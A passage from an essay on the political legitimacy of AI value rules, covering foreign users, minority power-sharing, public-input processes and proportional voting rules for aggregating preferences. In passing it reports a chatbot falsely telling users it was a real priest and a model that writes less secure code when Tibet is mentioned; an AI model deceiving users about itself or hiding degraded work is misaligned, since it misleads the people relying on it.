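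The account of autonomy that Abizadeh borrows from the philosopher Joseph Raz suggests another complaint, because it holds that manipulation, like coercion, can subject a person to someone else's will. If a law makes a chatbot refuse to discuss a subject, the teacher knows to look elsewhere, but if it makes the chatbot slant its answers without telling her, she may adopt a foreign government's opinion while thinking she has made up her own mind. Abizadeh's argument about borders concerns only coercion, and extending it to manipulation would be controversial, since advertisers and foreign broadcasters also try to influence people. But the extension explains why a hidden slant seems worse than an open refusal, even if the refusal deprives her of more information.

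An office in Nairobi that downloads a Chinese model is even further from being subject to Chinese law, because Chinese officials do not control how the office uses its copy. Exported models can still affect other countries, in the same way that American handguns affect Canada. American gun laws have no force in Canada, but Holder points out that widespread access to handguns in the United States makes it difficult for Canadians to limit them at home.

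Governments sometimes place foreigners directly under their laws. The national security law that Beijing imposed on Hong Kong in 2020 is written to cover offences committed abroad by people who have never lived there. If a parliament made it a crime for anyone in the world to retrain a model so that it stopped giving the approved answers, a Kenyan programmer would be subject to that law and could be arrested on a trip abroad.

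An AI value law usually affects foreign users without subjecting them to it. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) think the all-subjected and all-affected principles are closer than they look. They still see serious difficulties in the best version of the all-subjected principle they can find, and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle, since being under a law is one especially important way of being affected. This fits the foreign user fairly well. She has a claim to some influence over a rule that changes what she reads, but a weaker claim than someone the rule can also punish.

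### A say through governments

Christiano reaches a similar position with a different argument. The teacher doesn't share a common world with Americans, so Christiano's argument for an equal say doesn't cover her. But some of her interests depend on what Americans decide. Christiano thinks Canadians, Mexicans and Europeans should therefore have some say in what happens in the United States. For now, he would have states negotiate this for them, provided the governments really represent their people and none takes unfair advantage of another.

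Christiano doesn't regard this as ideal. State borders have no ultimate moral importance in his theory, and he hopes for regional and eventually global democratic institutions. But he thinks it would be very unwise to weaken the limited justice that existing democracies have achieved for the sake of something so speculative.

Outsiders have duties too. Holder explains that Canadians accept the winner of an American presidential election even if they think Americans chose badly, because overruling the choice would treat Americans as less capable of governing themselves than other peoples. Kenyans should likewise respect a democratic decision about which chatbots American officials use, though Kenya doesn't have to allow the same chatbots in its schools.

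Negotiation works best for people with powerful governments. India can offer or withhold access to ChatGPT's largest group of users. A country of five million people has no comparable leverage, and if its hospitals already depend on one foreign model, it may accept political answers it dislikes from that model to keep using it for medicine. If the supplier's government exploited that dependence, Christiano could call it unfair advantage-taking, though he admits his account of the idea is still speculative. Small states could do better by bargaining together, as European countries do on trade.

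His first condition fails for people whose governments don't represent them. Belarusians can't gain a say over Chinese AI through Alexander Lukashenko, who has kept power since 1994 partly by rigging elections. Lukashenko might well welcome a chatbot that avoids talking about protest. Even in a democracy, the government may speak mainly for the majority. If Turkey negotiated over how foreign chatbots describe its history, Kurdish speakers who lose such arguments in Ankara would probably lose again, this time in negotiations they had no part in.

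Foreign users need protection that doesn't depend on someone negotiating for them. The most useful protection is for a legislature to limit its rule to its own territory and let companies offer a different version elsewhere. Where one version must serve everyone, the legislature could at least publish what the rule changes, so that a user in Minsk can tell whether a refusal comes from the company or a government. Foreigners could also submit objections before the vote, as they already can when American agencies propose regulations. An objection is a poor substitute for a vote, but an exiled journalist can submit one without their home government's permission.

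### Can't their own governments regulate?

One reasonable but partial answer is that the teacher should take her complaint to Kenya's parliament, and several governments have shown that this can work. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country, added privacy information and age checks, and returned within a month. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Both restored access within about a month, after promises of better safeguards.

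But in all these cases, the government wanted a company to stop doing something specific. Making a foreign company explain Kenyan history fairly is harder, and a government that can only threaten to block a chatbot may harm its citizens more than the slant does. A block also has little effect on a model that people have already downloaded. And many governments would misuse the power. The teacher might prefer a foreign company's mild bias to answers written by a ministry that wants to hide its own corruption.

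A Kenyan user's complaint also depends on whether her parliament can refuse foreign chatbots. If it can, and it freely admits an American chatbot with American values over her objection, she has lost an ordinary Kenyan vote. If she belongs to a group that loses every such vote, she is part of a persistent minority in Kenya.

### Can companies adapt their models to each country?

Companies can do part of this with a simple instruction. When Tao and colleagues told the newer OpenAI models to answer like an average person from a particular country, the answers moved closer to that country's survey results in 71 to 81 percent of countries. Users of an open-weight model can go further and retrain it, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek-R1, if they have the money and know what to look for. CrowdStrike's results suggest that knowing what to look for is harder than finding the money, because few people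 would think to check whether mentioning Tibet makes a model write less secure code.

The attention a company gives foreign users also depends on how much revenue they bring in. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* compares ChatGPT with Pinterest, which earns $7.64 from each American user and 21 cents from each user elsewhere. At that ratio, a company would need about 36 foreign users to justify the attention it gives one American. Indians are numerous enough to get that attention anyway, but the speakers of a language used by two million people are not.

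A local version of a chatbot still has to adopt somebody's idea of local values. More Kenyans are Christian than Muslim, so a chatbot that answers like an "average Kenyan" would give a Muslim pupil in Mombasa her country's majority view. She might be better off with a model that can explain several views and lets her school choose among them. A company willing to build such a model would not need Congress or the Kenyan parliament to require it.

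## Can a group be given authority of its own over AI values?

A Muslim school in Mombasa that picks its own chatbot needs a company to keep offering that chatbot and a parliament to keep allowing it. The school's community would be more secure if the law let it decide what AI may say in its schools and stopped the majority from overruling its decisions. Several democracies already give language and ethnic groups this kind of power over teaching and culture.

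### Lijphart's four devices

The political scientist Arend Lijphart studied countries whose religious or language groups distrusted each other too much to accept ordinary majority rule. He called their solution consociation, meaning power-sharing among organised social groups. In *Consensus and Consensus Democracy* (1998), Lijphart explains that the Netherlands in 1917, Lebanon in 1943 and South Africa in 1994 all followed the same pattern. Every important group has ministers in the government, and groups receive seats and public posts in proportion to their size. Each group controls as many of its own affairs as possible and can veto decisions about its most vital interests.

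Belgium, where Dutch speakers outnumber French speakers, uses all four devices. Apart from the prime minister, the cabinet must have as many French-speaking ministers as Dutch-speaking ones. If three quarters of a language group's members of parliament object that a bill could seriously harm relations between the communities, parliament must suspend the bill while the cabinet looks for a solution. Separate Flemish, French and German-speaking communities run the schools. The German-speaking Community has only about 80,000 people in a country of nearly 12 million, so it could never win a national vote alone, but its own parliament makes its education laws.

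Power-sharing has a mixed record elsewhere. Wolff and Cordell, in *Power Sharing*, credit the Swiss, Austrian, Dutch and Belgian systems with long periods of stability, but not those of Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji and Malaysia. Horowitz (2014), in *Ethnic Power Sharing*, denies that Malaysia belongs among these systems, because it had no minority veto. He counted 78 countries, mostly outside the West, that had serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010. Only about 20 of them agreed to share power in central government. Nine of those arrangements lasted more than five years, and four to six worked reasonably well. This doesn't prove that majority rule would have done better, because countries tend to try power-sharing when their conflicts are already severe.

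Horowitz thinks the main difficulty is getting a majority to agree. Majorities prefer majority rule to the guarantees that minorities want, so a majority usually accepts guarantees only when it is temporarily weak, often after a long period of violence. A majority that comfortably wins every vote on AI values has no such reason to hand any of those decisions to a minority.

### Self-government without a territory

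Estonia's majority did give up some of its power, using an idea that the Austrian socialist Karl Renner proposed in 1899 for the Habsburg Empire, where Germans, Czechs and other nationalities often shared the same towns. A Catholic belongs to the same church in Vienna as in a village, and Renner thought a Czech could likewise belong to a Czech public body with its own elected council and schools. This is non-territorial autonomy, or self-government for a group's members wherever they live in a state. Otto Bauer, another Austrian socialist, developed the theory, but the empire never put their plan into practice.

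Smith (2016), in *Estonia*, explains how the country's law of February 1925 worked. The German, Russian and Swedish minorities, and any other with more than 3,000 people, could each open a national register, and citizens decided for themselves whether to enrol. Those who enrolled elected a Cultural Council of 25 to 60 members. The council took over the minority's public schools across the country, along with their state and local funding. It could also issue binding rules and, with the approval of two ministries, levy taxes, but only on people who had enrolled.

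Ethnic Estonians made up 88 percent of the population, and no treaty obliged them to go this far. Smith thinks they wanted the goodwill of other countries, but he also points out that politicians on both left and right had believed in the idea since before independence. The law's leading opponent, Jaan Tõnisson, accepted it in 1924 after German leaders agreed to limit it to schooling and culture. Parliament then removed social welfare and church affairs from the bill. A majority may be more willing to grant a narrow power than Horowitz's account of central government suggests.

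Germans, who made up 1.7 percent of the population, set up their institutions within a year, and Jews, who made up 0.4 percent, soon followed. The Estonian Jewish Museum's *Jewish Cultural Autonomy in Estonia and Its European Significance* reports that the share of Jewish pupils who attended Jewish schools rose from about a third in the early 1920s to over half by the mid-1930s. A Jewish secondary school that opened in 1923, before the law, may account for some of that increase. Smith concludes that, at least until Estonian democracy collapsed in 1934, autonomy eased ethnic tensions without ending them.

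Neither the much larger Russian minority nor the Swedes ever used the law. Both were poorer and less organised than the Germans, and the ordinary school law already gave them classes in their own language wherever at least 20 children needed them. So a right to self-government may do little for a group that lacks money and leaders, and a good general law can sometimes make that right unnecessary.

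The Sámi parliaments of Norway, Sweden and Finland are the best-known bodies of this type today, although the Sámi also have claims as an Indigenous people that other minorities don't share. Norway's opened in 1989, and its electoral roll grew from about 5,500 people that year to more than 20,000 in 2021. To vote, people must declare that they consider themselves Sámi and have a family connection to the language or to someone on the roll. The Norwegian parliament keeps most of the power, since the Sámi Parliament can't levy taxes and depends on state grants. But the Sámi Parliament sets the curriculum for teaching the Sámi languages, within the ministry's limits on hours and resources.

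### What would the devices look like for AI?

In the imagined case, parliament passed a law that tests every public chatbot for traditional values, and the religious minority voted against it. The equivalent of a shared cabinet would be a guaranteed seat for the minority on the board that writes the test. If the board decides by simple majority, the minority's member may be outvoted every time, as Guinier warned. Belgium's cabinet avoids this by normally deciding by consensus, and the board could do the same for questions about the minority itself.

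A veto needs to be limited to a short list of vital interests, such as how chatbots describe the community's worship, marriages and schools. Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution lets each main ethnic group protect its "vital interest" but doesn't define the term, which encourages politicians to invoke it for almost anything. The Belgian procedure is safer because it only delays a bill and requires ministers to respond.

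When a minority vetoes a rule about chatbots, companies go on deciding what their chatbots say, whereas vetoing a mine leaves the land as it was. A veto over chatbot rules therefore suits a community that is satisfied with the current answers, but it doesn't help one whose complaint is about the company.

Proportional representation would apply to the people who grade the answers. Suppose 40 evaluators vote on each answer, an answer needs 30 approvals to pass, and a community with 5 percent of the population has two evaluators. Their votes matter only when exactly 28 or 29 of the other 38 approve. If both found an answer about their faith insulting, it would still pass if everyone else approved it. To prevent this, the board could also require answers about a community to be approved by that community's evaluators, though it would then need more than two of them.

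Autonomy would give the community the most authority. It could elect a council, as Estonia's Jews did, and the council would write the rules for chatbots in the community's own schools, clinics and advice centres. The national test would still apply everywhere else. In *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies*, Lijphart (2004) recommends publicly funded, autonomous schools for religious groups, and control over a school's textbooks would naturally extend to its chatbot.

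### Why not let each user choose?

Many chatbots let people write their own instructions, so a believer can already ask for answers that respect her faith. This is useful, but it gives her no authority, because the company can remove the option and parliament can forbid it. Such instructions also work badly for children, who seldom choose what their school uses, and for anyone who doesn't know which bias to correct.

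A council can do things that its members can't do separately, such as buying a model for 30 schools, paying experts to test it, and making a company answer complaints. It can also settle what counts as an accurate account of the community's beliefs, whereas hundreds of users would each write different instructions. But members are bound by decisions they voted against.

Individual settings are most valuable to people who dislike their group's decisions. A council might therefore choose the chatbot in its classrooms but have no say over the one on a member's own phone.

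### Can a model follow a community's rules?

A council with legal power over AI values is still a proposal, but some communities have built tools of their own. Norway's Sámi Parliament started Divvun, a group that makes spelling checkers and other software for the Sámi languages. Catholic Answers, an American religious organisation, launched a chatbot called Father Justin in April 2024. It soon told users that it was a real priest, and within days the organisation changed the character to a layman. The people who ran the chatbot understood at once why the answer was unacceptable, so no court or regulator had to step in.

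Swiss universities went further with Apertus, an open model they released in September 2025. They wrote a charter of Swiss values and had another model score possible answers to controversial questions by how well they fit the charter. A smaller community could use the same method, but someone would have to write its charter, and it would need a lot of technical help.

Developers can also train a model on what a community's members prefer. In *ComPO* (2025), Kumar, Park and colleagues used replies that people had voted for in different Reddit forums. Models matched a forum's preferences much better when their training included the forum's name, and did worse when the researchers substituted the name of a random forum. But popular replies aren't the same as agreed rules, since members of a religious forum might vote for a joke that no elected council would approve.

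A council could instead write down its rules and give them to a model with each use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads a written policy and judges whether a text breaks it, so a community could change its policy without retraining the model. In OpenAI's tests, the larger version judged a text correctly under several policies at once only 46 percent of the time. Newer models may well do better, but a school would still need people to check the results. The system also only filters answers written by another model.

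Filtering can't supply an answer that no model gives. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied much more than the responses of 21 models. A community with unusual views may reject every answer the models give and have to write its own examples of what it wants.

### Would vetoes bring AI policy to a halt?

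Horowitz's strongest objection to consociation is that it leads to deadlock. Each group can block the others' demands, so the government often can't act on the disputes it was set up to settle. Belgium went 541 days without a full government in 2010 and 2011. Cyprus adopted a power-sharing constitution in 1960, and the Greek Cypriot majority abandoned it three years later, with disastrous results. Deadlock is also hard to escape, because the minority fears losing its guarantees more than it dislikes the stalemate.

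Lijphart replies that democracies built on broad coalitions perform about as well as majoritarian ones on economic growth, inflation, unemployment and public order, and elect more women and members of minorities. But his comparison includes countries such as Sweden, which has coalitions and proportional elections without ethnic vetoes, so it is better evidence for including minorities in government than for giving them vetoes.

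The objection hardly affects autonomy, since a council that runs its own schools needs no one else's agreement. Horowitz himself describes how Belgium coped with deadlock by moving more and more decisions from the national government to the regions. If the board in charge of the values test couldn't agree on how chatbots should teach marriage, it could let each school system decide. It couldn't do this with chatbots that everyone uses, so any veto over those should expire after a few months if the board hasn't found a compromise by then.

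### Does autonomy trap people in fixed groups?

Renner's plan would have required every citizen to choose one nationality from an official list. In *Political autonomy or cultural minority rights?*, Bauböck (2004) objects that such a choice isn't really free. People could change nationality, but they couldn't form a new group, belong to two or refuse to belong to any. He thinks a society divided this way may become segregated, and gives the example of South Tyrol in northern Italy, where the state shares out public jobs by language group. An AI system could make such segregation worse if each community's children heard about the others only from their own community's chatbot.

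Voluntary membership removes much of the compulsion. Estonians who never enrolled on a register kept all their ordinary rights and paid no cultural tax. In Brussels, parents can send a child to a French- or Dutch-language school without registering as members of either community, and most pupils in the Dutch-language schools now come from homes where Dutch isn't the main language. A community's chatbot could be open to outsiders in the same way. Identities also change even where institutions reinforce them. In the Netherlands and Austria, people once lived almost entirely within religious or political blocs, but Horowitz reports that the blocs broke down after the Second World War as people became less religious and more middle class. He doubts ethnic divisions will fade so easily.

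Someone still has to decide who may join. ENTAN (2021), a research network on non-territorial autonomy, asks whether a group should admit people with only a loose connection to it. If anyone can enrol, outsiders could take over a small council, but if the council decides who can enrol, it can keep out people it dislikes. In 2015 Finland's Supreme Administrative Court ordered the Sámi Parliament to add 93 people to its electoral roll, and in 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee held that Finland had violated Sámi rights by interfering. A membership register can also endanger members if a hostile government obtains it.

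For AI, a group might not need to define itself by ancestry. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, found that a short written description of a person's values predicted that person's judgments better than demographic facts did. People of any ethnicity who agree on how a chatbot should treat their children could form an association based on a written statement of their views, and leave when they no longer agree with it. This would suit a religious community better than a language group, whose members may not share the same values.

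### What happens to people who belong to no group?

Bosnia shows how badly a closed list can treat people who aren't on it. The constitution that ended the war in 1995 reserves the three-member presidency for one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb, and gives each of these peoples five of the 15 seats in parliament's upper house. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for either. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held in *Case of Sejdic and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* that this was discrimination. The court accepted that the rules had helped to stop a war marked by genocide, but found that the country had since become safer and that power could be shared without totally excluding other people. It did not require Bosnia to adopt simple majority rule.

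Slaven Kovačević, a political adviser, complained as a voter that the system kept him from supporting the candidates he preferred. He won when the European Court of Human Rights declared in *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2023) that nobody should have to vote only along ethnic lines. The court's Grand Chamber threw the case out in June 2025, without ruling that the system was fair. According to Vanspauwen (2025), in *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina [GC]*, the judges found that he had hidden information about his Croat affiliation and insulted the court's president. They also held that he was attacking the constitution in general and was not a victim himself.

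The European Court of Human Rights hasn't changed its position on candidates. Zlatan Begić, a member of parliament who doesn't identify with any of the three peoples, could not become chair or deputy chair of his chamber, and his colleagues never got to vote on his nomination. The court ruled for him in *Case of Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026). But Bosnia still has the rules the court condemned in 2009, because the groups that benefit from them can block any amendment.

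A parliament that wanted to share power over AI should therefore avoid naming the groups in its constitution. It could let any association with enough members apply for a seat on the board, and reserve some seats for people who belong to no association. Estonia's threshold of 3,000 was low enough for a Jewish population of around 4,400, but smaller communities could not use the law. Such communities would need a good general chatbot and the right to complain about it more than they would need a council.

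### Can a council overrule its own members?

A community that loses every national vote can itself leave some members permanently outvoted. Suppose its council sets the school chatbot to present only the strictest interpretation of the faith, and a more liberal tenth of the members lose every council vote. They have the same complaint against the council that the community has against parliament.

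Estonia's Jewish council handled such a division quite well. Its members argued fiercely, but it accommodated both Hebrew and Yiddish schools, and both Zionists and their opponents. Belgium has relied on judges. In 2022 its Constitutional Court struck down the Flemish Community's detailed targets for secondary schools, after Catholic and Steiner schools complained that the targets left too little room for their own approaches.

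The people with the most at stake may be too young to vote. A gay pupil at a religious school might ask the chatbot a question she could never ask a teacher. The council can reasonably have the chatbot explain what the faith teaches, but it shouldn't be able to make it lie about the law, hide a helpline or report her question to her parents. She should also be able to use another chatbot outside school. These limits protect a few basic interests and still leave the council free to teach a morality that most of the country rejects.

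### Which rules must be the same for everyone?

Rules that protect everyone, such as those against helping people make weapons or commit fraud, can't vary from one community to another. Estonia and Norway both found a workable arrangement for such limits, in which the national parliament sets the outer bounds and the minority decides freely within them. A parliament could publish a short list of dangerous activities that every model must refuse to help with, and let a community's council decide how its own chatbots discuss marriage, history and God.

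The majority might try to extend the list. If it called every answer that contradicts traditional values unsafe, it would take back all the authority it had granted. A court or a joint committee would have to check that each item on the list protects people from serious harm and not just from views they dislike.

A council's rules also apply only within its own institutions, so they don't affect what chatbots tell outsiders about the community. The community's influence over those answers depends on its seats, evaluators and limited veto on the national board, where it has to persuade people who can usually outvote it.

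## How can public-input processes find the people they always outvote?

A national board that wants to protect people who usually lose has to find out who they are. A community with an elected council can speak for itself, but other people may lose every time without having organised or even knowing that anyone shares their views. Public-input processes (surveys, online votes or assemblies that collect people's views on how AI systems should behave) could help to find them, because they can record how each person answered many questions.

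AI companies have run the best-known public-input processes, and they can ignore the results. But a parliament could use the same methods to write a law on AI values, and it would then need to know whether the same people had lost on every question.

### What have companies asked the public?

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the sample roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on proposed rules or add their own. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The organisers kept rules that did well in both groups and left out those that divided the groups, such as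 whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights. They then trained a model on the rules they kept. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that this model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than a model trained on a developer's own principles, and did equally well at language and mathematics.

Leaving out a divisive rule stops the larger group from imposing its answer, but it leaves the company to decide the question. The method also protects only groups that the software detects. The software might not detect a religious community that makes up 2 percent of participants and votes like everyone else except on religion. If 90 percent of the other participants accept a rule that the whole community rejects, the rule still has 88 percent support.

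OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared. It adopted some of the resulting changes, postponed or rejected others, and left disagreement among participants to future research.

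An average agreement rate of 80 percent can hide a group that keeps losing. If 95 percent of people agreed with the Model Spec 82 percent of the time, the other 5 percent could agree with it only 42 percent of the time, and the average would still be 80 percent.

The same participants had also rated criteria for a good answer, and could write their own. OpenAI released the criteria in two versions in January 2026. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe a full set of around 15,000 criteria, some of which conflict, and a core set of up to four popular, compatible criteria for each prompt. They acknowledge that the core set often reflects the dominant views among participants. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, the full set includes a request for relevant Islamic context, but the core set doesn't.

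When the researchers tested both versions on new answers, each matched the crowd's overall preference in about three quarters of comparisons. So this check may not reveal that a rule has dropped a minority's view. Participants couldn't rate criteria that others had written, so even the full set doesn't show whether a person who made an unusual request was alone or had many silent supporters.

Assemblies would let people explain their objections to each other. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make community assemblies part of international AI governance, was working on their design in September 2026. But assemblies are usually small. If organisers choose 100 people at random, a community that makes up 2 percent of the population has about a 13 percent chance of having no members there.

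### Counting who keeps losing

Organisers can start with a table that has a row for each participant and a column for each question. For each vote, they mark whether the participant's choice became the rule. A participant's loss rate is the share of the votes they cast that lost.

Some people will lose often by bad luck, so organisers need to know how many to expect. If each person has a 46 percent chance of losing each vote, as on the committee of 101 independent voters, about 1 person in 2,400 will lose ten in a row (0.46¹⁰). A survey of 1,000 people has roughly a one-in-three chance of including at least one such person, and less than a 1 percent chance of including three or more. If 30 of the 1,000 lose all ten, bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

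Most questions aren't so evenly divided, and the baseline changes with the split. If 30 percent of people lose each vote, only one or two in a thousand should lose at least eight out of ten by chance. For any mixture of questions, a computer can work out the baseline by randomly reassigning each question's votes among participants, keeping the totals the same, and counting the frequent losers. After thousands of these shuffles, organisers can see whether the real survey has more frequent losers than chance would produce.

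Organisers also need to find out what the people who are often outvoted have in common. Comparing loss rates by religion, language, ethnicity, age and region will reveal communities they thought to ask about, but will miss people who share an outlook and no census category, such as parents of different faiths who all want school chatbots to avoid giving moral advice. Organisers can find these groups by sorting participants according to how they voted.

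This second method can mislead, because software will find groups even in random votes. If organisers pick out people who lost the same ten votes, the group is bound to have a high loss rate on those votes. A fairer test uses half the questions to form the groups and the other half to measure how often each group loses.

A person who is outvoted on ten questions about how chatbots describe religion may have only one underlying disagreement with the majority. Organisers should therefore count losses by subject, and ask participants how much each question matters to them. Even then, a group that often loses on AI questions is a persistent minority only if it also loses on most other issues.

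### Losers the count can miss

A general survey of 1,000 people, like the national polls on AI, includes too few members of a small community to measure its views. If organisers recruit 200 members separately, the margin of error on their answers falls to about 7 percentage points. Organisers can weight these answers less in the national total so the community doesn't count for more than its share. But this works only for communities the organisers already suspect are often outvoted.

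Missing votes can also make loss rates misleading. Someone who votes on only three questions and loses all three has a loss rate of 100 percent, but if the chance of losing each vote is 46 percent, this will happen to about one in ten people who vote three times. Organisers should compare her with others who cast the same number of votes. They should also check who stopped early, because people who dislike every option may give up after a few questions, and the loss rates of those who remain will then make the process look fairer than it was.

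If organisers check 200 groups, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking unusual by luck, they should expect about ten false alarms. Demanding stronger evidence from every group would reduce these, but it would also make small groups even harder to find. It is better to treat the first results as leads and ask the same groups new questions. Repeating the survey also helps because opinions change. OpenAI reported that many teams in its grant programme on democratic input found that public opinion changed frequently, even from day to day.

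No calculation can find people who never took part, so their loss rate is unknown rather than zero. OpenAI's requirement that participants read English excluded most of the world's population, and the teams in its grant programme had trouble reaching people across the digital divide. Jehovah's Witnesses might decline a process that looks too much like politics. Comparing participants with a census shows which large groups are missing, but not which small ones are. To find those, organisers have to ask at churches, clinics and community associations.

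People can also lose because nobody asked the question they care about. OpenAI selected its prompts in advance, while Anthropic let participants propose rules. Letting participants propose rules is better for finding unexpected complaints, as long as enough other people see and vote on the proposals.

### Why averaging can defeat the same people every time

A parliament votes on one bill at a time, and different people may win each vote. An AI system may instead apply one rule to millions of cases. If the rule goes against a group in one case, it may do so in every similar case without another vote.

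Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a proposal to guide self-driving cars with answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked millions of people whom such a car should save in an unavoidable accident. Other researchers had suggested representing each person's answers as a list of weights, for example on the number of people saved or their ages. The car would score its options using the average of everyone's weights.

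Averaging people's preferences may not produce a compromise. Suppose 60 people give cautious chatbot answers a weight of +1 and 40 people give them −1. The average is +0.2. The system uses scores only to rank answers, so +0.2 has the same effect as +1. The more cautious answer always wins, and the 40 people's input changes none of the system's decisions.

When a person's priorities consist of several weights, they can be drawn as an arrow, and the angle between two people's arrows shows how much they disagree. Feffer and colleagues assumed two groups, identical priorities within each group, and cases spread evenly in all directions. They found that the minority won less than its share of disputed cases, and that the shortfall grew as the groups disagreed more. In their model, a 40 percent minority wins about 37 percent of disputes when the arrows are at right angles, 26 percent at 150 degrees,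 11 percent at 170 degrees and none when the arrows point in opposite directions.

People can also misreport their priorities to shift the average in their favor. Feffer and colleagues found that if both groups do this and the result stabilizes, the majority wins every dispute. Using one randomly chosen person's priorities in each case would give the minority its share of decisions and leave nobody with a reason to lie. But a chatbot that worked this way could contradict itself from one day to the next.

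Chatbot developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers, then use the comparisons to train a reward model that gives each possible answer a single score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that this method treats disagreement as noise around one correct judgment. Under ideal conditions, the reward model follows the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, and ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative.

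The Borda count doesn't always favour the majority. Suppose 60 people prefer answer X to Y and Y to Z, while 40 prefer Y to Z and Z to X. X wins 60 percent of its comparisons on average. Y wins 70 percent, because 40 people prefer it to X and everyone prefers it to Z, so the smaller group gets its first choice. Without Z, however, X would win 60 to 40, so the minority's success depends on which alternatives the developer offers.

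Some developers discard evidence of disagreement before training. Halpern and colleagues note that many keep only the majority's choice for each comparison. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that developers often filter out examples on which people disagree. Both practices remove the records most useful for calculating loss rates later.

### Sharing ten decisions 60 to 40

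*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) points out that under majority rule, a fixed bloc of 51 percent that always votes together wins every decision. The paper looks for rules under which a group wins a share of decisions over time that roughly matches its share of the voters. Such rules express Guinier's idea of taking turns mathematically.

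Sequential Phragmén is a voting rule adapted from a method that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894 for parliamentary elections. Every decision adds a fixed number of points, which the supporters of the winning option share. The rule chooses the option that would leave its supporters with the lowest running total per person. People who have won often already have high totals, so they gradually become less likely to win the next decision.

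Suppose 60 people always oppose 40 others, and the winning side spends 120 points on each decision. That is 2 points per person when the larger group wins and 3 when the smaller group wins. The larger group wins ties.

| Decision | Larger group's total if it wins | Smaller group's total if it wins | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Larger |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Smaller |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | Larger |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | Larger (tie) |
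| 5 | 8 | 6 | Smaller |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | Larger |
| 7 | 10 | 9 | Smaller |
| 8 | 10 | 12 | Larger |
| 9 | 12 | 12 | Larger (tie) |
| 10 | 14 | 12 | Smaller |

The larger group wins six decisions and the smaller group wins four. Like cumulative voting, the rule doesn't require anyone to say in advance who belongs to which group, so it can protect people the organisers haven't identified.

Chandak and colleagues prove that if a fraction *α* of voters agree on all *T* decisions, at least one of them will be on the winning side in at least *αT* decisions, rounded down. In a perfectly united bloc, everyone wins that often. In a looser group, different members may win each time, so an individual can do much worse than the group. The guarantee also shrinks if the group agrees on only some of the decisions.

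Researchers tested several proportional rules on ballots from 15 counties in California and Colorado, where people vote on many offices and proposals at once. The most successful was Proportional Approval Voting, which considers all the decisions together and gives a voter one point for her first win, half a point for her second, a third for her third, and so on. Compared with choosing the most popular option each time, it spread wins more equally among voters and hardly reduced their average number of wins.

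In another experiment, the researchers used Moral Machine answers to train a separate model for each of 197 countries. They had these models vote on 100 dilemmas chosen to divide them, and compared the results with those of a single model trained on equal numbers of answers from every country. The single model picked the most popular option in 84 percent of the dilemmas. Proportional voting rules gave the less successful countries more wins than the single model did. Equal representation in the training data therefore didn't give every country a proportional share of the decisions.

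Sequential Phragmén has weaknesses that would matter for an AI value law. It counts every decision equally, so an official who controls the order could schedule trivial questions for the turns when the minority is due to win. Voters can also cheat, for example by pretending to oppose a popular rule so that its passage doesn't count as a win for them. Chandak and colleagues note that no proportional method for this kind of voting can prevent such tactics entirely.

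### Can one fixed rule give everyone a share?

Sequential Phragmén changes its choices as the record of wins grows. A developer may prefer a single fixed scoring rule, since users and regulators can inspect it and know what to expect. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) proved in *The End Justifies the Mean* that such a rule can be proportional over time.

They replace the ordinary average with the angular mean. This is the arrow with the smallest total squared angle from everybody's arrows, after counting each group by its size. If 60 percent of people point in one direction and 40 percent in the opposite direction, an arrow at *x* degrees from the larger group is 180 − *x* degrees from the smaller one. The rule therefore minimises

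0.6*x*² + 0.4(180 − *x*)²,

which gives *x* = 72. If the cases are spread evenly in all directions, two arrows that are *d* degrees apart agree on a fraction 1 − *d*/180 of comparisons. The rule thus agrees with the larger group on 60 percent of comparisons and with the smaller group on 40 percent. An ordinary average would agree with them on 100 percent and zero.

The theorem holds for any number of groups. If a group has a fraction *α* of the voters, the angular mean is at most (1 − *α*) × 180 degrees from that group, so in the long run it matches the group's preferences on at least a fraction *α* of comparisons.

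The proof assumes that developers know everyone's priorities, that those priorities can be described as a weighted sum of features, and that the cases are spread evenly in all directions. Questions to a chatbot are probably not spread that evenly, although the rule remained proportional when the researchers tested it on uneven cases. The guarantee also holds only on average. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed rule of this type can ensure proportionality within every small batch of cases, though the problem shrinks as batches grow.

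A more serious limit is that a group can agree with a rule without having influenced it. If two groups disagree only about caution, the rule can be 72 degrees from the larger group only if it gives most of its weight to something neither group cares about, such as answer length. Ranking answers by length will agree with each group about half the time, much as a coin toss would, so the smaller group gets its 40 percent largely by luck.

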